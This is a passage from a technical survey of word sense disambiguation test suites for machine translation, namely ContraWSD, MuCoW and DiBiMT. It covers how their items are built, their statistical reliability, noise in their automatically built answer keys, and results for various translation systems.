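Rios and colleagues also calculated Spearman's correlation across individual senses. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For German–English, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with a sense's number of occurrences and 0.77 with its relative frequency, meaning the sense's share of all occurrences of its noun. For German–French, both correlations were 0.58.

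These two measures correspond to different explanations. A sense may be hard because the training data has too few examples for the network to learn its translation, or because another sense of the same noun is so much more common that the network favours it. The correlations are too similar to tell which matters more. Separating the two would require some senses that are rare in absolute terms but dominant for their noun, and others that are frequent but less so than another sense of the same noun.

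Sense frequency affects Transformers as well as recurrent networks. Rippeth, Carpuat and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context*, grouped the senses in a different test set by relative frequency, and their Transformers did worse on the low-frequency ones. Anyone who repeats the analysis on ContraWSD should recount the senses in their own training data, because the frequencies stored with the items come from particular WMT corpora.

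### Two attempts to help, and how much noise there is

Rios and colleagues built ContraWSD partly to test two ways of giving a network information about word senses. Both use sense embeddings, which represent each sense of a word with its own list of numbers, so *mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device get different lists. Separate software learned these embeddings from large collections of German text and assigned a sense to each content word based on its context.

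The first method labeled every content word in the German input with its sense. The second linked words with similar senses within a document into lexical chains. It compared each content word with those in the five preceding sentences and linked two words if the similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. If *Absatz* was linked to *Wirtschaft* ("economy") and *Verkauf* ("sale"), for instance, the network received all three words together, which makes "sales" a more likely reading than "heel". Both methods kept the total embedding size the same so that a larger network could not explain any gain.

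| System | German–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| No additional information | 70.95% | 70.23% |
| Sense labels | 71.38% | 69.98% |
| Lexical chains | 70.34% | 70.83% |

Sense labels solved 31 more items than the plain system when translating into English, and lexical chains solved 40 more when translating into French. But each method did worse than the plain system on the other language pair, and the four changes average 0.04 points.

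All the systems scored the same items, so they should be compared item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the new system solves and $c$ the number that only the old one solves. If the two are equally good, $b - c$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. A gain of 31 items exceeds 1.96 standard deviations only if the systems disagree on fewer than about 250 items ($b + c$), or 3.5% of the total. For the French gain, the limit is about 6%. The 2017 paper doesn't give the number of disagreements, but two separately trained networks that each fail on 29% of the items could easily disagree on more than that.

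The calculation also ignores the grouping of items by sense, for which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a separate formula. If a single sense went from 40 solved items out of 100 to 71, it would account for the whole English gain. There were also four comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one looks good by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which model is better need both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

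Ordinary training choices can change accuracy much more. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang and colleagues retrained a recurrent system with several components from the Transformer, and its German–English accuracy on ContraWSD rose from 84.0% to 88.1%.

The evidence for sense labels and lexical chains is stronger for rare senses, where outside information ought to help most and where Rios and colleagues saw the largest improvements. Sense labels raised accuracy on the rarest German–English senses from 31% to 37%, and lexical chains raised it from 52% to 64% on the French senses with 51 to 100 occurrences. However, lexical chains lowered accuracy by 6 points on the French senses with 101 to 200 occurrences, and sense labels lowered it by 3 points on the rarest French senses. Each class contains between 6 and 17 senses, so the gains justify little more than repeating the experiment with several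 training runs.

### The score depends on the mix of senses

ContraWSD's designers gave rare senses a far larger share of the test items than they have in ordinary text, so an accuracy of 71% does not mean that the system mistranslates 29% of the ambiguous nouns there.

The frequency table allows a rough correction. Weighting each sense by the lower end of its frequency class (5,000 for the class 5,001–10,000, 20 for the class 21–50) gives an accuracy of about 93% for the same German–English system and about 92% for the German–French system. The weights are crude, and the correction assumes that the text to be translated resembles the training data. Still, the system's accuracy depends far more on the mix of frequent and rare senses than on any of the changes that Rios and colleagues tried.

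A figure like the 93% is useful for estimating how often readers will meet a wrong noun. The 71% is better for testing whether a system can use context when the correct sense is the less frequent one, and it leaves more room for systems to differ. An improvement on the 14 rarest senses would barely change the 93%, because those senses make up less than half a percent of the weighted total.

The mix also makes the two languages harder to compare. About a quarter of the French senses belong to the rarest class, compared with a sixth of the English ones, and French items have fewer wrong translations to compare with the correct one. The two scores of about 70% therefore do not show that the systems were equally good at both languages.

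### Sentences that do not settle the meaning

The suite pairs the German sentence *Sehen Sie die Muster?* with the reference *Do you see the patterns?* and the contrastive translation *Do you see the examples?* Either translation could be right, and as with the pronouns in ContraPro, only the surrounding text would show which the speaker meant.

The human check gives a rough idea of how common such items are. The annotators saw random samples of 100 to 150 items without the surrounding sentences, and their errors include both undecidable items and plain mistakes. With samples this small, the margin of error is 3 to 4 points for the 96% and 4 to 5 points for the 93%, so the difference between the languages may be due to chance. Each language pair had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two annotators would have disagreed.

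Rios and colleagues concluded that solving the task fully requires wider context, and they recorded where each sentence occurs in its original corpus so that others could test this. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) tested it with much larger systems in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*. Their Transformer solved 97.0% of the German–English items from the sentence alone, slightly more than the human estimate, and versions trained on whole documents reached 97.4% to 97.9%. They called the task "more-or-less solved" and concluded that it had never needed document context.

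If the sentence-level system guesses right on half of the undecidable items, at most about 6% of the items can be undecidable. This limit is less certain because the test sentences come from public corpora, and a system that has trained on a sentence with its translation can pick the right word even where a careful reader can't. Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2018), in *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, could not rule out that some online systems had trained on these corpora. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained on very large web crawls, which may also overlap with them.

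### Thirty-five nouns

The 71% score depends on which nouns were selected. If the 84 English senses were a random and independent sample, the differences between the class averages in the frequency table would alone give that score a margin of about 5 points. Adding sentences for the same senses would not reduce this margin.

The senses are not a random sample. A noun had to have distinct translations in the tables, enough example sentences in the corpora and meanings that the designers could separate by hand. Even then, senses can overlap. The 2017 suite lists "job" and "place" as senses of *Stelle*, but *position* can translate both. This doesn't prevent scoring, because the program only compares listed words. However, Rios and colleagues had to drop *Stelle* in 2018, when they cut the suite to 20 nouns to check systems' own translations.

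ContraWSD tests only nouns, which keeps out grammatical clues but also leaves out verbs and adverbs. The 2018 paper notes that these accounted for a substantial share of the word-choice errors in earlier analyses of translation systems. A high score is therefore evidence about a few dozen German nouns. Adding words or languages by the same method would require cleaning and clustering each new list by hand.

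## Ambiguous words collected automatically in MuCoW

ContraWSD covers only 65 nouns in two translation directions because people had to clean and sort every word list. In 2019, Raganato and colleagues automated this work to build MuCoW (multilingual contrastive word sense disambiguation), a suite with 1,911 ambiguous words from eleven languages and their English translations sorted into senses. Nobody checked the individual items, so a MuCoW score depends partly on how well the software sorted the senses.

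### From *Eingabe* to a sentence pair

The German noun *Eingabe* can mean a petition to an authority or the input of data. To find such words, Raganato and colleagues ran word alignment software over nine collections of translated text, including parliamentary proceedings, UN documents, TED talks and film subtitles. They kept a source word if the software linked it to at least two different target words, at least ten times each.

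The software linked *Eingabe* to *input* 177 times, to *typing* 50 times, to *petition* 21 times and, mistakenly, to *the* 13 times. Twelve English words reached the threshold of ten links.

The next step uses BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary built automatically from WordNet, Wikipedia and other resources. Each of its almost 16 million entries stands for one meaning and lists words for it in many languages. Three entries contain *Eingabe*.

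| Meaning | English words in BabelNet | Also among the twelve aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| Request to an authority | petition, request, postulation | petition |
| Factor of production | factors of production, input, resource | input |
| Entering data | input, data entry | input |

The program keeps only words that appear in both BabelNet and the aligned list. This removes *the*, but also *typing* and *submission*, which can be good translations. Losing them does little harm, because the suite only leaves out sentences with these translations. The program then merges clusters that share a word. The last two entries share *input*, so they merge, leaving *Eingabe* with two senses, *petition* and *input*.

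BabelNet often splits meanings more finely than a translator would, so the program then merges two senses if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. It discards words that end up with a single sense.

Finally, the program draws 20 random sentences for each sense. They must be longer than ten words, and neither the ambiguous word nor its translation may occur twice. The program then replaces the word's English translation with one from another cluster. If the human translation were *At its last meeting, the committee also examined the residents' petition*, the contrastive translation would end in *the residents' input*.

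This invented example shows why it is hard to do without a human check. *Input* can also mean comments or suggestions, so the altered sentence is fluent and close to the original meaning. Other substitutions may be too easy to detect. The published procedure has no step that adapts the article, so *an input* would become *an petition*, and a system could reject it without using the German source. ContraWSD's designers had screened their items for several clues of this kind. Raganato and colleagues argued that BabelNet already does some of this filtering, for example by mostly matching singular with singular, and that manual correction would be too expensive in so many languages.

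### How similar two senses may be

The similarity threshold determines how many senses the suite has. If it is too high, one meaning stays split into two and the program labels correct translations as wrong. If it is too low, distinct meanings merge and the word disappears from the suite.

Raganato and colleagues compared three kinds of embedding at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.65, using ContraWSD's hand-made German–English clusters as the standard. An automatic sense counted as correct only if all its words belonged to one ContraWSD cluster and no other automatic sense contained words from that cluster. Precision is the share of automatic senses that are correct, and recall is the share of true senses that the program finds. They cared more about precision, so they used the F0.5 score, which combines the two but gives precision more weight.

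They then took 50 random German words that had at least two senses before the embedding step, and had a person sort the translations.

| Embedding | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared words only) | – | 33% | 48% | 35% |
| Nasari | 0.55 | 54% | 31% | 47% |
| SW2V | 0.3 | 67% | 28% | 52% |
| SW2V | 0.5 | 46% | 42% | 45% |
| FastText average | 0.35 | 54% | 27% | 45% |
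| FastText average | 0.45 | 50% | 35% | 46% |

They chose SW2V with a threshold of 0.3 for all languages, although the manual check covered only German.

The annotator judged only 18 of the 50 words truly ambiguous. That figure describes the candidates before the embedding step, so it doesn't mean that 64% of the words in the finished suite are unambiguous. The percentages give a rough estimate of the step's results. Fifty words with two senses each make 100 senses, of which 33 are correct at 33% precision. If those 33 are 48% of the true senses, there are about 69 true senses, which is close to the annotator's count of 68 (32 words with one sense and 18 with two).

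At the chosen setting, a recall of 28% on 69 senses means the program found about 19 correct senses, and a precision of 67% means it found about 29 senses in total. So roughly 14 of the 50 words would have stayed in the suite, with 10 wrong senses among them. The recall understates the program's performance because it includes the 32 senses of unambiguous words, which do not belong in the suite. The program found about half of the 36 or so senses that do belong.

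### The highest score a perfect system could reach

Neither the 2019 paper nor its 2020 successor gives a human accuracy, so MuCoW has no measured ceiling. The precision figure allows an estimate.

Most words have two senses. If the program wrongly merges them, the word drops out and no faulty item results. The wrong senses that remain must therefore mostly be splits of a single meaning. In an item based on such a split, at least one "wrong" translation is also right, and even a perfect system has no reason to prefer the reference. If it chooses at random among the reference and $k$ equally good alternatives, it solves the item with probability $1/(k+1)$. With a share $w$ of faulty items, the ceiling is

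$$1 - w \cdot \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

A system that always prefers the more common of two synonyms gets only half of their items right, since each supposed sense has the same number of sentences and the system fails on every item for the less common synonym.

The manual check suggests that about a third of the senses are wrong. But it covered only about 29 senses, so the margin of error is about 17 points and the true share could be between a sixth and a half.

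| Share of faulty items | Ceiling with one correct alternative | Ceiling with two |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 92% | 89% |
| One third | 83% | 78% |
| One half | 75% | 67% |

The middle row is the best guess for German–English. A perfect system would then score around 80%, compared with about 96% for a human annotator on ContraWSD. The estimate leaves out faults other than split senses, such as sentences that don't show which sense is meant, which would lower a perfect system's score further. But a good system may prefer the reference word more often than chance, even among synonyms, because the human translator chose it for that sentence.

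### Eleven, nine and sixteen directions

Raganato and colleagues published two variants of MuCoW. The scoring variant has 239,708 sentence pairs with contrastive translations and covers translation into English from eleven languages: Czech, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Latvian, Lithuanian, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The translation variant has 15,600 source sentences for systems to translate in nine directions, four into English from Finnish, German, Lithuanian and Russian, and five from English into those four languages and Czech. The four directions into English are in both variants, so together they cover 16 distinct directions.

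These numbers are easy to mix up. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *DIBIMT*, attributed all 16 directions to the scoring variant.

The 240,000 pairs are not independent tests, because they reuse at most 80,120 sentences, up to 20 for each of the 4,006 senses in the scoring variant. Each sentence appears in about three pairs, with different words in place of the ambiguous one. Coverage also varies widely by language. Spanish has 515 ambiguous words and German 259, but Lithuanian has 10 and Latvian 5, because there was much less translated text to search in those two languages. An accuracy score for Latvian would describe only those five words.

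### The same three systems on two suites

Raganato and colleagues scored three German–English systems on both ContraWSD and MuCoW. They trained two themselves, an LSTM and a Transformer. The third, a deep LSTM from the University of Edinburgh's entry to WMT 2017, was trained on more data.

| System | BLEU | ContraWSD | MuCoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 30.3 | 77.55% | 60.50% |
| Transformer | 33.3 | 86.42% | 66.98% |
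| Edinburgh's deep LSTM | 35.1 | 86.72% | 68.80% |

The three systems rank in the same order on both suites and by BLEU. This mildly supports the automatic method, since two rankings of three systems would match by chance one time in six. The order of the top two is also less certain than it appears in the table, because they differ by about 22 of more than 7,000 items on ContraWSD, which is practically a tie. The plain LSTM is clearly behind on both suites, by about 9 points on ContraWSD and 6 to 8 on MuCoW.

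Every system scores 17 to 19 points lower on MuCoW than on ContraWSD. Faulty items could explain much of this difference. If a third of the items were faulty, with two correct alternatives each, and the others were as hard as ContraWSD's, Edinburgh's system would solve 86.7% of the sound items and a third of the faulty ones. Its overall score would be 68.9%, almost exactly its real score. With one correct alternative per faulty item, it would score 74.5%, leaving about 6 points of the difference unexplained.

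The same two assumptions predict 62.8% and 68.4% for the plain LSTM, but it scored 60.5%. So the sound items are probably harder too, at least for a weak system. MuCoW has over seven times as many German words as ContraWSD, whose designers chose words with clearly distinct translations.

The estimated ceiling on MuCoW is near 80%, so a large part of the 31 points that Edinburgh's system misses may be impossible for any system to gain. Always choosing each noun's most common sense would solve about 47% of the German–English items (259 words with 548 senses). The plain LSTM scores only 13 points higher.

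Scores in different languages are also hard to compare. Edinburgh's systems reached 78.8% from Czech, 72.4% from Russian, 62.9% from Romanian and 62.7% from Turkish. Their BLEU scores were almost equal for Czech and Russian, and higher for Romanian than for either. The Czech system may be better at choosing word senses, or the software may have sorted the Czech words better. Finding out which is true would require a manual check in each language.

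MuCoW accuracy is most useful for comparing systems on identical items. A quoted score should come with the variant, the direction, and the score of a known system. The difference between ContraWSD and MuCoW scores varies from system to system, so a MuCoW score can't be calculated by subtracting 18 points from a ContraWSD score.

### A version that comes with its training data

Four of the nine text collections in the 2019 scoring variant, including the European Parliament proceedings, were also in the WMT training data. The three systems were trained on WMT data, so they may have seen some of the test sentences. A wrong choice also doesn't show whether a system had hundreds of training examples of a sense or none.

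Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *An Evaluation Benchmark for Testing the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities*, supplied training sets along with the test sentences. For each sense, they put up to 100 sentences into the test set, but never more than half of those available, and the training set drew on the rest. They also left out film subtitles and replaced word alignment with a simpler search, which reduces all words to their dictionary forms and then looks for a noun in the source sentence and one of its BabelNet translations in the target sentence. This finds more examples in languages with many word endings.

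The German noun *Krebs* can mean a crab, a disease or a sign of the zodiac. In this version, the program merged the last two senses, which is harmless because both translate to *cancer* in English. For *Quelle*, the program used embeddings to merge "well" with "spring" and kept the sense of "source" or "informant" separate.

The resulting test suite has 206,395 sentences and covers ten translation directions, between English and each of Czech, Finnish, French, German and Russian. Systems produce their own translations, and a script searches these for words from the correct and incorrect clusters. Raganato and colleagues trained two Transformers for each direction, one on a "Small" training set and one on a "Big" one. The "Small" set contains the sentences with ambiguous words plus other sentences from the European Parliament, and the "Big" set adds further collections. None of the added sentences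 contain any of the ambiguous source words, so both models were trained on the same examples of those words.

The table groups the German–English F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, by how common each sense is in the training data. For *Krebs*, for instance, "cancer" makes up 98.1% of the training examples and "crab" 1.9%.

| Sense's share of the noun's training examples | Small (1.4 million sentence pairs) | Big (3.7 million) |
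|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 20–40% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 40–60% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 60–80% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 80–100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accuracy depends as steeply on sense frequency on MuCoW as it did on ContraWSD, and here the frequencies are exact counts. In the other nine directions, accuracy on the rarest senses was between 0.39 and 0.71 with the Big training set, and accuracy on the most common senses was always above 0.9.

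More text helped even though it contained no further examples of the ambiguous words. The overall F1 score rose in eight of the ten directions and fell slightly from Russian into English and from English into French. Raganato and colleagues suggest that additional text gives a model more robust representations of words. It may also have helped that they filtered the added sentences only by their source words, so *crab* could still occur as the translation of another German noun, giving the model more practice in producing it.

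The paper's recall figures don't match its definition of recall. It defines precision as the share of correct words among the outputs where the script finds any listed word, and recall as the share of correct words among all test sentences. Recall defined this way can't exceed precision, because it divides the same number by one at least as large. But for the Small Czech–English model the paper reports 89% recall and 77% precision. The GitHub page for Helsinki-NLP's *MuCoW* confirms that the 2019 and 2020 tables use a different recall from the printed definition, and the scripts now compute both.

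The published recall seems to leave out sentences with a wrong translation and divide the number of correct ones by the correct ones plus those where the script found nothing. If so, the Czech–English recall by the printed definition is about 70%, and the F1 score is about 0.74 instead of 0.83. Scores within a table can still be compared fairly, but the absolute recall and F1 values are inflated, so precision is safer to quote.

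The 2020 paper doesn't repeat the manual check of senses, and many near-synonyms may remain as separate senses. The program should merge senses with a similarity above 0.3, but in four of the five directions out of English, the remaining senses have an average similarity of 0.35 to 0.38. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though it may calculate the average differently from the similarity it uses for merging.

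Raganato and colleagues also computed a weighted precision, which gives wrong choices partial credit for their similarity to the correct sense. For English–French, this raises precision from 73% to 83%. The increase corresponds to an average similarity of 0.37 between the wrong choice and the correct sense, about the same as between that direction's senses overall (0.38). So the model did not confuse similar senses more often than distinct ones. This result depends on the reliability of the embeddings, which were also used to decide which senses to merge. If they failed to merge two equivalent senses, the weighted precision would also treat those senses as distinct.

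### Later uses and criticism

In *The MUCOW word sense disambiguation test suite at WMT 2020*, Scherrer, Raganato and Tiedemann (2020) still used the 2019 version for the WMT competition, where they couldn't control the participants' training data. Rippeth and colleagues used the 2020 version and traced 20,545 of its English–German sentences back to their original documents so that systems could use the surrounding text.

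Rippeth and colleagues also read 50 random examples in which their systems got different results, and found that the suite had very rarely put synonyms into different senses. In the case they print, women wash clothes in a *stream*. The system wrote *Strom* where the reference has *Bach*, and the suite counted this as an error. They consider the two words nearly synonymous. Many German speakers would disagree, because a *Strom* is a large river or an electric current, so even people can find it hard to decide whether a sense is wrongly split.

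Rippeth and colleagues conclude that such noise is insignificant, which goes a little further than their sample allows. If all systems choose the same common synonym, they all fail, and the item never appears among those with different results. Rippeth and colleagues add that noise should affect all systems equally. In that case comparisons between systems remain valid, but the scores themselves may still be inaccurate.

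*ACES* (2022), a test set for the automatic metrics that grade translations, also draws on MuCoW. In one item, the German sentence is a question about the meaning of *Brühe* (broth), and the metric has to score a translation with *vegetable stock* above one with *penny stock*. An earlier study had automatically extracted clue words like *vegetable* and *penny*, which show the sense of *stock*. *ACES* reports that some clue words were not specific enough to one sense, so its creators checked them all by hand and replaced the bad ones.

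Martelli and colleagues name two limits of MuCoW: its automatic construction introduces errors, and it treats all words in a cluster as interchangeable. For an English–German example about returning pasta to the *pot*, the suite accepts *Topf* and *Kochtopf*, but also *Blumentopf* (flower pot) and *Nachttopf* (chamber pot). This matters most when a script checks a system's own output, since it would count *Nachttopf* as correct. It matters less when a system scores given translations, because the reference keeps the translator's word and such clusters only supply wrong translations that are absurd and therefore easy to reject. Martelli and colleagues built their own benchmark, DiBiMT, which also takes its senses from BabelNet but relies on people to curate the accepted and rejected translations, for eight translation directions from English.

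## Checking the translations that systems write

Scoring requires a system's probabilities, which the online services and rule-based systems in the WMT competition don't provide. WMT therefore asks test suite designers for source sentences, which every participant translates along with the main test set.

Raganato and colleagues give two more reasons for the change. First, a system might never write the sentences it has to score. Vamvas and Sennrich later found that a system's rankings do not always match what it writes, particularly in distilled models, which learn from the translations of a larger model. Second, someone has to construct the wrong translations for scoring, which is difficult in languages with many word endings.

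An output-based suite avoids both problems. The system translates the source sentence, and a program searches the translation for words listed as right or wrong. This creates a new problem, because the system may use a word that nobody listed.

### Four outcomes of a word search

For WMT 2018, Rios and colleagues turned ContraWSD into a suite that checks the translations systems write. For each sense of a German noun, they listed the English words that count as correct. The table applies this method to invented translations of the sentence in which someone joins a queue (*stellte mich in die Schlange*). Its last column gives the rule in the version of MuCoW that Raganato and colleagues entered at WMT 2019.

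| Words found | Possible output | WMT 2018 suite | MuCoW at WMT 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only right ones | I got in the queue | Correct | Correct |
| Only wrong ones | I got in the snake | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both | I got in the queue, but the snake was long | A person decides | Wrong |
| Neither | I waited my turn | A person decides | No verdict |

When the program finds both kinds of word, it is usually because the German noun occurs twice. In one sentence about hedge funds, *Anlagen* means "investments" both times, but Edinburgh's 2017 system translated it once as *assets* and once as *plants*, so a person has to mark one right and the other wrong. When the program finds neither kind, the system has either used a good synonym missing from the list or left the noun untranslated, and a person has to read the translation to tell which.

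The two automatic verdicts can also be wrong, because the program doesn't match English words to the German words they translate. It might find *line* elsewhere in the sentence and count the German noun for a queue as correctly translated. Rios and colleagues consider this rare. Such a match can cause a wrong verdict only if the system translated the noun itself with an unlisted word. If the system wrote *snake*, the program finds words for both senses and a person checks the sentence.

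Rios and colleagues removed items they couldn't score with a word search. They removed every sentence with *Stelle*, because a system writing its own translation may well use *position*, which covers both senses. They also removed any sentence whose reference translation contained words for two senses of the noun, such as *investment* for *Anlage* and *attachment* for some other German word. For the remaining nouns, they extended the lists of translations by hand, so that *sold* and *selling* count as correct for *Absatz* in the sense of "sales".

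The final suite has 20 nouns with 45 senses in 3,249 sentences. Because some sentences contain a noun twice, there are 3,363 occurrences to judge. A person had to check the translations of about 5% of them, or roughly 170 per system and 3,200 for all 19 systems compared. About a quarter of the translations checked by hand were correct. The manual check therefore raised each system's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.3 points and hardly changed the ranking.

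### Three years of progress on twenty nouns

Rios and colleagues tested all 16 German–English entries from 2018, along with three Edinburgh systems from 2016 and 2017, including the top-ranked system of 2016.

| System | Accuracy | Wrong sense | Untranslated | BLEU on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh 2016, syntax-based | 81.3% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 36.1 |
| Edinburgh 2016, neural | 81.1% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 41.3 |
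| Edinburgh 2017, neural | 86.3% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 43.5 |
| RWTH Aachen 2018 | 93.6% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 48.4 |
| An anonymous rule-based service | 51.4% | 47.8% | 0.7% | 22.0 |
| RWTH Aachen 2018, unsupervised | 47.2% | 48.9% | 3.9% | 18.6 |
| LMU Munich 2018, unsupervised | 43.3% | 49.8% | 6.9% | 17.9 |

The best system's error rate fell by two thirds between 2016 and 2018. More training data explains part of this, since a large web crawl multiplied the available sentence pairs in 2018. But one 2018 entrant, Ubiqus, beat Edinburgh's 2017 entry by 2 points without using the crawl.

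The two Edinburgh systems from 2016 differ by more than 5 BLEU points but choose word senses equally well. This fits reports from human judges at the time that neural systems wrote much more fluent sentences than the older ones but made almost as many mistranslations. Over all the systems, though, accuracy and BLEU on news agree fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72, so they put about 86% of pairs of systems in the same order.

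Unsupervised systems learn from separate texts in the two languages, without any translated sentence pairs. A system that always used the same translation for each noun would get 20 of the 45 senses right, or 44% if every sense had equally many sentences. The two unsupervised systems score about 44%, and Rios and colleagues confirm from the outputs that these systems mostly used one translation per noun whatever the context. The Munich system almost always translated *Preis* ("price" or "prize") as *call*.

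A scored suite has no equivalent of the column for untranslated words, because every sentence in it contains some translation of the noun. One neural entrant in 2018 left 4.7% of the nouns untranslated and mistranslated about twice as many.

### MuCoW without a human reader

Raganato and colleagues could not read the doubtful outputs because dozens of systems took part in the nine translation directions of their WMT 2019 version. Instead, they reported precision, which ignores outputs without a listed word, and recall, which counts them as failures. They used the same two measures in the 2020 version.

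The share of outputs that contain a listed word depends on the target language. The lists contain dictionary forms, and a Finnish or Czech noun can take many other forms. When the script found no listed word, it reduced every word of the output to its dictionary form and searched again. The table gives the average share.

| Direction | Exact forms only | With dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 83% | 85% |
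| English–German | 67% | 69% |
| English–Czech | 62% | 75% |
| English–Russian | 59% | 73% |
| English–Finnish | 52% | 68% |

Even after the second search, the script could not classify almost a third of the German and Finnish outputs. German compounds can also cause it to miss good translations. In one English sentence, a policeman leaves his *side arm* in a subway bathroom, and the accepted word is *Waffe* ("weapon"). The script doesn't recognise *Dienstwaffe* ("service weapon"), which is a better translation.

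The published recall figures are inflated in the same way as those of the 2020 version, but the true shares of right, wrong and unlisted words can be worked out from the published precision and recall. Facebook's system, the best from English into German, has a precision of 74.5% and a published recall of 70.1%, so it used a right word in about 56% of the sentences, a wrong one in 19% and no listed word in 24%.

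### Senses from the news and senses from films

Most WMT systems specialise in news, so Raganato and colleagues labelled a sense as out-of-domain if more than half of its example sentences came from film subtitles. They reported precision separately for in-domain and out-of-domain senses.

| Direction | System | In-domain senses | Out-of-domain senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Facebook | 83% | 56% |
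| English–German | Johns Hopkins University | 78% | 38% |
| English–Czech | Charles University (2018 system) | 97% | 80% |
| English–Czech | Online service B | 98% | 57% |
| English–Finnish | Online service G | 94% | 81% |
| English–Finnish | NICT | 90% | 58% |

The English–German words have just over two senses on average, so choosing at random would give a precision of about 50%. On subtitle senses, Facebook's system is barely above that and Johns Hopkins' is below it, which suggests that the Johns Hopkins system tends to choose the sense more typical of news instead.

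Raganato and colleagues suspect that online services cope better with unfamiliar text because they train on a greater variety of it. This fits the Finnish results, but in Czech the university systems did much better than the services. Subtitles are also colloquial, and a sense that occurs mainly in films is probably rare in the training data, so precision can't separate the effect of the domain from the effects of style and rarity.

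The answer key is another source of error. It gives credit for *Blumentopf* when the pot is for pasta, and for *air* it can both accept wrong translations and reject reasonable ones. The software put the German words *Luft*, *Luftraum* and *Aura* into one sense and *Miene* and *Ausdruck* ("facial expression") into the other. A system therefore gets credit for using *Aura* for the air in which dry leaves fly around, but gets an error for using it to translate a silent man's *thoughtful but contented air*, where it is a reasonable choice.

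### Word lists for each sentence in DiBiMT

For DiBiMT, Martelli and colleagues had professional translators write a separate answer key for each sentence. The first version, from 2022, has about 600 English sentences, with keys for Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. The sentences are usage examples from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary and average nine words. Each tests a noun or verb with at least three senses. The translators discarded a quarter of about 800 candidates, including those that did not give enough context to settle the meaning.

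For *He poured a shot of whiskey*, the Italian key accepts *goccio* ("drop") and *bicchierino* ("small glass") and rejects *sparo* ("gunshot"). The translators made the keys by correcting the words that BabelNet lists for each sense. On average across the five languages, they removed 42% of BabelNet's suggestions and added 54% of the words in the final keys. When two sentences used a word in the same sense, the translators accepted the same set of translations for both in only 55% of cases.

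These figures are a problem for any suite that takes its lists directly from BabelNet. MuCoW is less affected than they suggest, because it keeps only words that also occur as translations in real texts, and because the translators removed only 25% of the German suggestions. But one fixed list per sense can't account for the differences between sentences.

A program labels each output GOOD, BAD or MISS. MISS means that the output contains no word from either list. Accuracy is the number of GOOD outputs divided by the total number of GOOD and BAD outputs. Martelli and colleagues tested seven systems and averaged the results over the five languages. The table shows five of the systems and the mean of all seven.

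| System | Accuracy | Error by sense rank | Error by number of senses | Errors towards the most frequent sense | Errors towards any more frequent sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 60.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 56.1% | 86.2% |
| OPUS | 32.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 57.2% | 88.1% |
| mBART50 | 31.9% | 78.8% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 89.1% |
| M2M100 (large) | 27.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 57.7% | 88.2% |
| Google Translate | 20.1% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% | 86.9% |
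| Mean of all seven | 32.5% | 76.6% | 70.9% | 57.1% | 88.0% |

The last four columns are the benchmark's bias measures. To calculate the error by sense rank, Martelli and colleagues group the sentences by how common the tested sense is among the word's senses (most frequent, second most frequent and so on), then average the groups' error rates. The next column does the same but groups sentences by how many senses the word has. Every group counts equally, so a system that fails only on rare senses does much worse on these measures than on ordinary accuracy. Both measures are noisy because few sentences test the rarest senses or the words with the most senses.

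The other two measures cover only the errors. In 57% of them, the system used a translation of the word's most frequent sense, and in 88% it used a translation of some sense more frequent than the right one. If the right senses were spread evenly over the frequency ranks and systems made errors at random, the first figure would be at most 33%, because each word has at least three senses, and the second would be about 50%. The errors are clearly biased towards common senses. This is also true of DeepL, which makes far fewer errors than the other systems.

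### The outputs that nobody counted

MISS outputs make up 38% of the total, and 48% when the tested word is a verb. The translators examined a sample of 70 MISS outputs per language and identified causes.

| Cause | Share of uncounted outputs |
|---|---|
| Translation unrelated to the source word | 23% |
| Word left out of the translation | 19% |
| Wrong word missing from the list | 18% |
| Software found the wrong dictionary form | 12% |
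| Software split the text wrongly | 11% |
| Good word missing from the list | 11% |
| English word copied unchanged | 5% |

Most of these outputs are failures of the translation system. Unrelated words, omissions, unlisted wrong words and copied words make up 65%, while good translations missing from the list make up only 11%. The two kinds of software error don't show whether the translation was good. If accuracy were calculated over every sentence, the average would be between 24% and 33%, so the reported 32% is near the top of the possible range.

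The exclusions also affect comparisons because each system has its own set of uncounted sentences. Two systems with equal accuracy may have succeeded on quite different sentences. With about 370 judged sentences per system and language, an accuracy near 25% has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points.

That margin is larger than the effects Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues measured on DiBiMT in *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information* (2022). They continued training a Transformer on sentences in which software had labelled the nouns with their senses. DiBiMT accuracy rose from 24.0% to 25.0% in German and fell from 26.4% to 25.8% in Spanish, changes too small to mean much. On a larger English–German set, which Emelin, Titov and Sennrich built from sentences resembling the training data, the error rate fell from 12.3% to 11.2%, a statistically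 significant improvement.

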